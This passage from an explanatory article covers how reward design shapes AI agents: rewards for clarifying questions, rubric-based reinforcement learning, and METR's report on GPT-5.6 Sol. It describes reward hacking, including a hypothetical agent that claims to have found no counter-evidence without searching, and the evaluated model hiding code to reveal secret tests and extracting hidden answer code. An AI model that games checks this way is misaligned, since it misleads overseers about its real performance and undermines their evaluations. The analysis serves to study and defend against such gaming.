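In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses the details of what the user wants and gives complete code, while the other asks about them first. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. A reward for immediate success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Simulating the next two or three turns gave the question a much higher reward.

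The resulting model, based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems in conversation, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original when prompted to ask questions. On separate questions that it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%. It also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so it had learned to ask more often as well as at better moments.

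This reward closely fits the definition of value of information, because it counts the reply's effect on the result, including what the agent does with the answer. But it depends on the simulated user, who may be more patient or better informed than a real one. The rating for engagement could also reward questions even when the answers don't help. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants partly addresses these concerns. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original, though some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

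### Work without an answer key

Developers increasingly use rubrics to reward reports, advice and other open-ended work. They write a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the designers' idea of quality explicit, but, like the ward bonuses, it is a proxy.

A rubric for a research report might give credit for considering evidence against the conclusion. An agent could search for such evidence, or it could skip the search and write that it found none, much as a game-playing agent rewarded for placing wards could drop one at its feet. If the judge sees only the report, both approaches earn the same credit, and skipping the search takes far less work.

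*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) describes two ways such training goes wrong: the judge mistakenly accepts criteria that stronger judges reject, or it correctly applies a rubric that leaves something out. To study the second, Mahmoud and colleagues had strong language models compare answers from before and after training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges of the same kind preferred the earlier answers when assessing overall quality without a rubric. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were wordier, less accurate and less relevant, which the rubric did little to penalise. A better judge can't fix this, because it would only apply the incomplete rubric more reliably.

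The judges without a rubric were also language models, so "overall quality" here is a model's judgment rather than a human's. But because the judges with and without a rubric were similar, the difference is less likely to come from the judges themselves.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that the reward in training drifted away from a separate measure of quality. It randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, the same ones for all attempts at a task, so that an agent can't rely on a fixed template. If all criteria have equal weight and every selection has the same size, an answer's average score over many selections equals its score on the full rubric. The answer that scores best on average therefore stays the same, and any benefit has to come from how training reaches it. Leaving out criteria also can't add one that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair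 the rubric before training begins.

### Finding the scorer instead of the solution

Tasks with automatic checks have a different weakness, because an agent that can run programs may be able to access the checks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

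| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbade, and it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review changed none of its conclusions.

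The post describes an evaluation, so it can't show which training rewards produced this behaviour. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. But the behaviour is what one would expect from an agent that has learned to pass checks by any available means.

Two of METR's examples also involve gathering information. In one, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Neither step completed any of the work, but both made a high score more likely later. If U in Howard's formula is the score, this information was extremely valuable. IGPO would also reward steps like these. In the bridge example, opening a file with the answer could raise the right year's probability from 0.10 to nearly 1 and earn about 0.90, more than the honest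 search. CollabLLM would reward them too if it used the same score to judge its simulated continuations.

Designers can count such runs as failures, as METR's standard method does, but only when they detect them. In training, every undetected run counts as a success, and with GRPO the step where the agent found the tests gets the same positive advantage as the rest of the run.
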